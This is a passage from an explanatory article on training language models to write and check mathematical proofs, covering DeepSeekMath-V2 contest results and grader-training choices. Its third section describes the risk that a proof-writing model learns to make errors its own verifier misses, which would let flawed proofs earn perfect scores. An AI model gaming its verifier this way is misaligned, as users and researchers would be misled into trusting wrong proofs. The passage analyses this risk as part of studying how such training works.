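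Results graded by mathematicians are stronger evidence. To produce them, a single model wrote 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best ones in up to 16 rounds. It fully solved five of six problems from IMO 2025, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model typically identified real faults in its own proofs. The results come from heavy computation as well as training, so they don't show how well the model grades a single proof in one pass.

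### When one model is both writer and grader

As the writer improves, most of its answers become right, and a grader can score well by accepting everything. Chen and colleagues prevent this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They also drop problems where every answer was wrong, since these are usually too hard for the model.

Training a model to solve problems and check solutions in the same update can let solving dominate. Chen and colleagues compared this mixture with alternating between phases of training on each task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 38.9% when trained only to solve, 37.2% with the mixture and 40.3% with alternation. Alternation also scored highest for both smaller models, though it led by only about one point for the 3-billion-parameter model.

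A more serious risk is that the proof writer learns to make errors that its verifier misses. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the writer starts each round as a copy of the latest verifier, and later verifiers start from a model trained on both writing and verifying proofs, so the two probably share weaknesses. Shao and colleagues therefore retrain the verifier on new proofs that are hard to check.

Mathematicians labelled these proofs at first, but a program did all the labelling in the last two rounds. It collected many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults they reported. A proof got a low score if enough analyses reported faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, and a score of 1 if no analysis reported a confirmed fault. The program could discard unclear cases. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

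Repeated analyses can't catch a fault that the verifier misses every time. If that is the proof's only fault, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

### Problems whose answers can't be checked

Some of the benefit of this training carries over to new subjects. After S2R training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 61.1% to 90.8% on StrategyQA, which contains commonsense questions, and from 37.9% to 61.6% on logic problems. Most of this gain came before reinforcement learning, and some of it probably comes from learning to answer in the expected way. These tests also have reference answers, and their scores measure how often the model answers correctly, not how often it successfully corrects itself.

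DeepSeekMath-V2 provides the most relevant evidence for problems without a final answer that a program can check, since its proofs could not be checked that way. But mathematicians could still grade the proofs, both to train the first verifiers and to confirm the contest results. On an open research problem, a user might have only the approvals from the model's own 64 checks to go by. Shao and colleagues don't report how often wrong proofs pass all 64 checks, and 24 contest problems, of which the model fully solved 20, are too few to estimate that rate.
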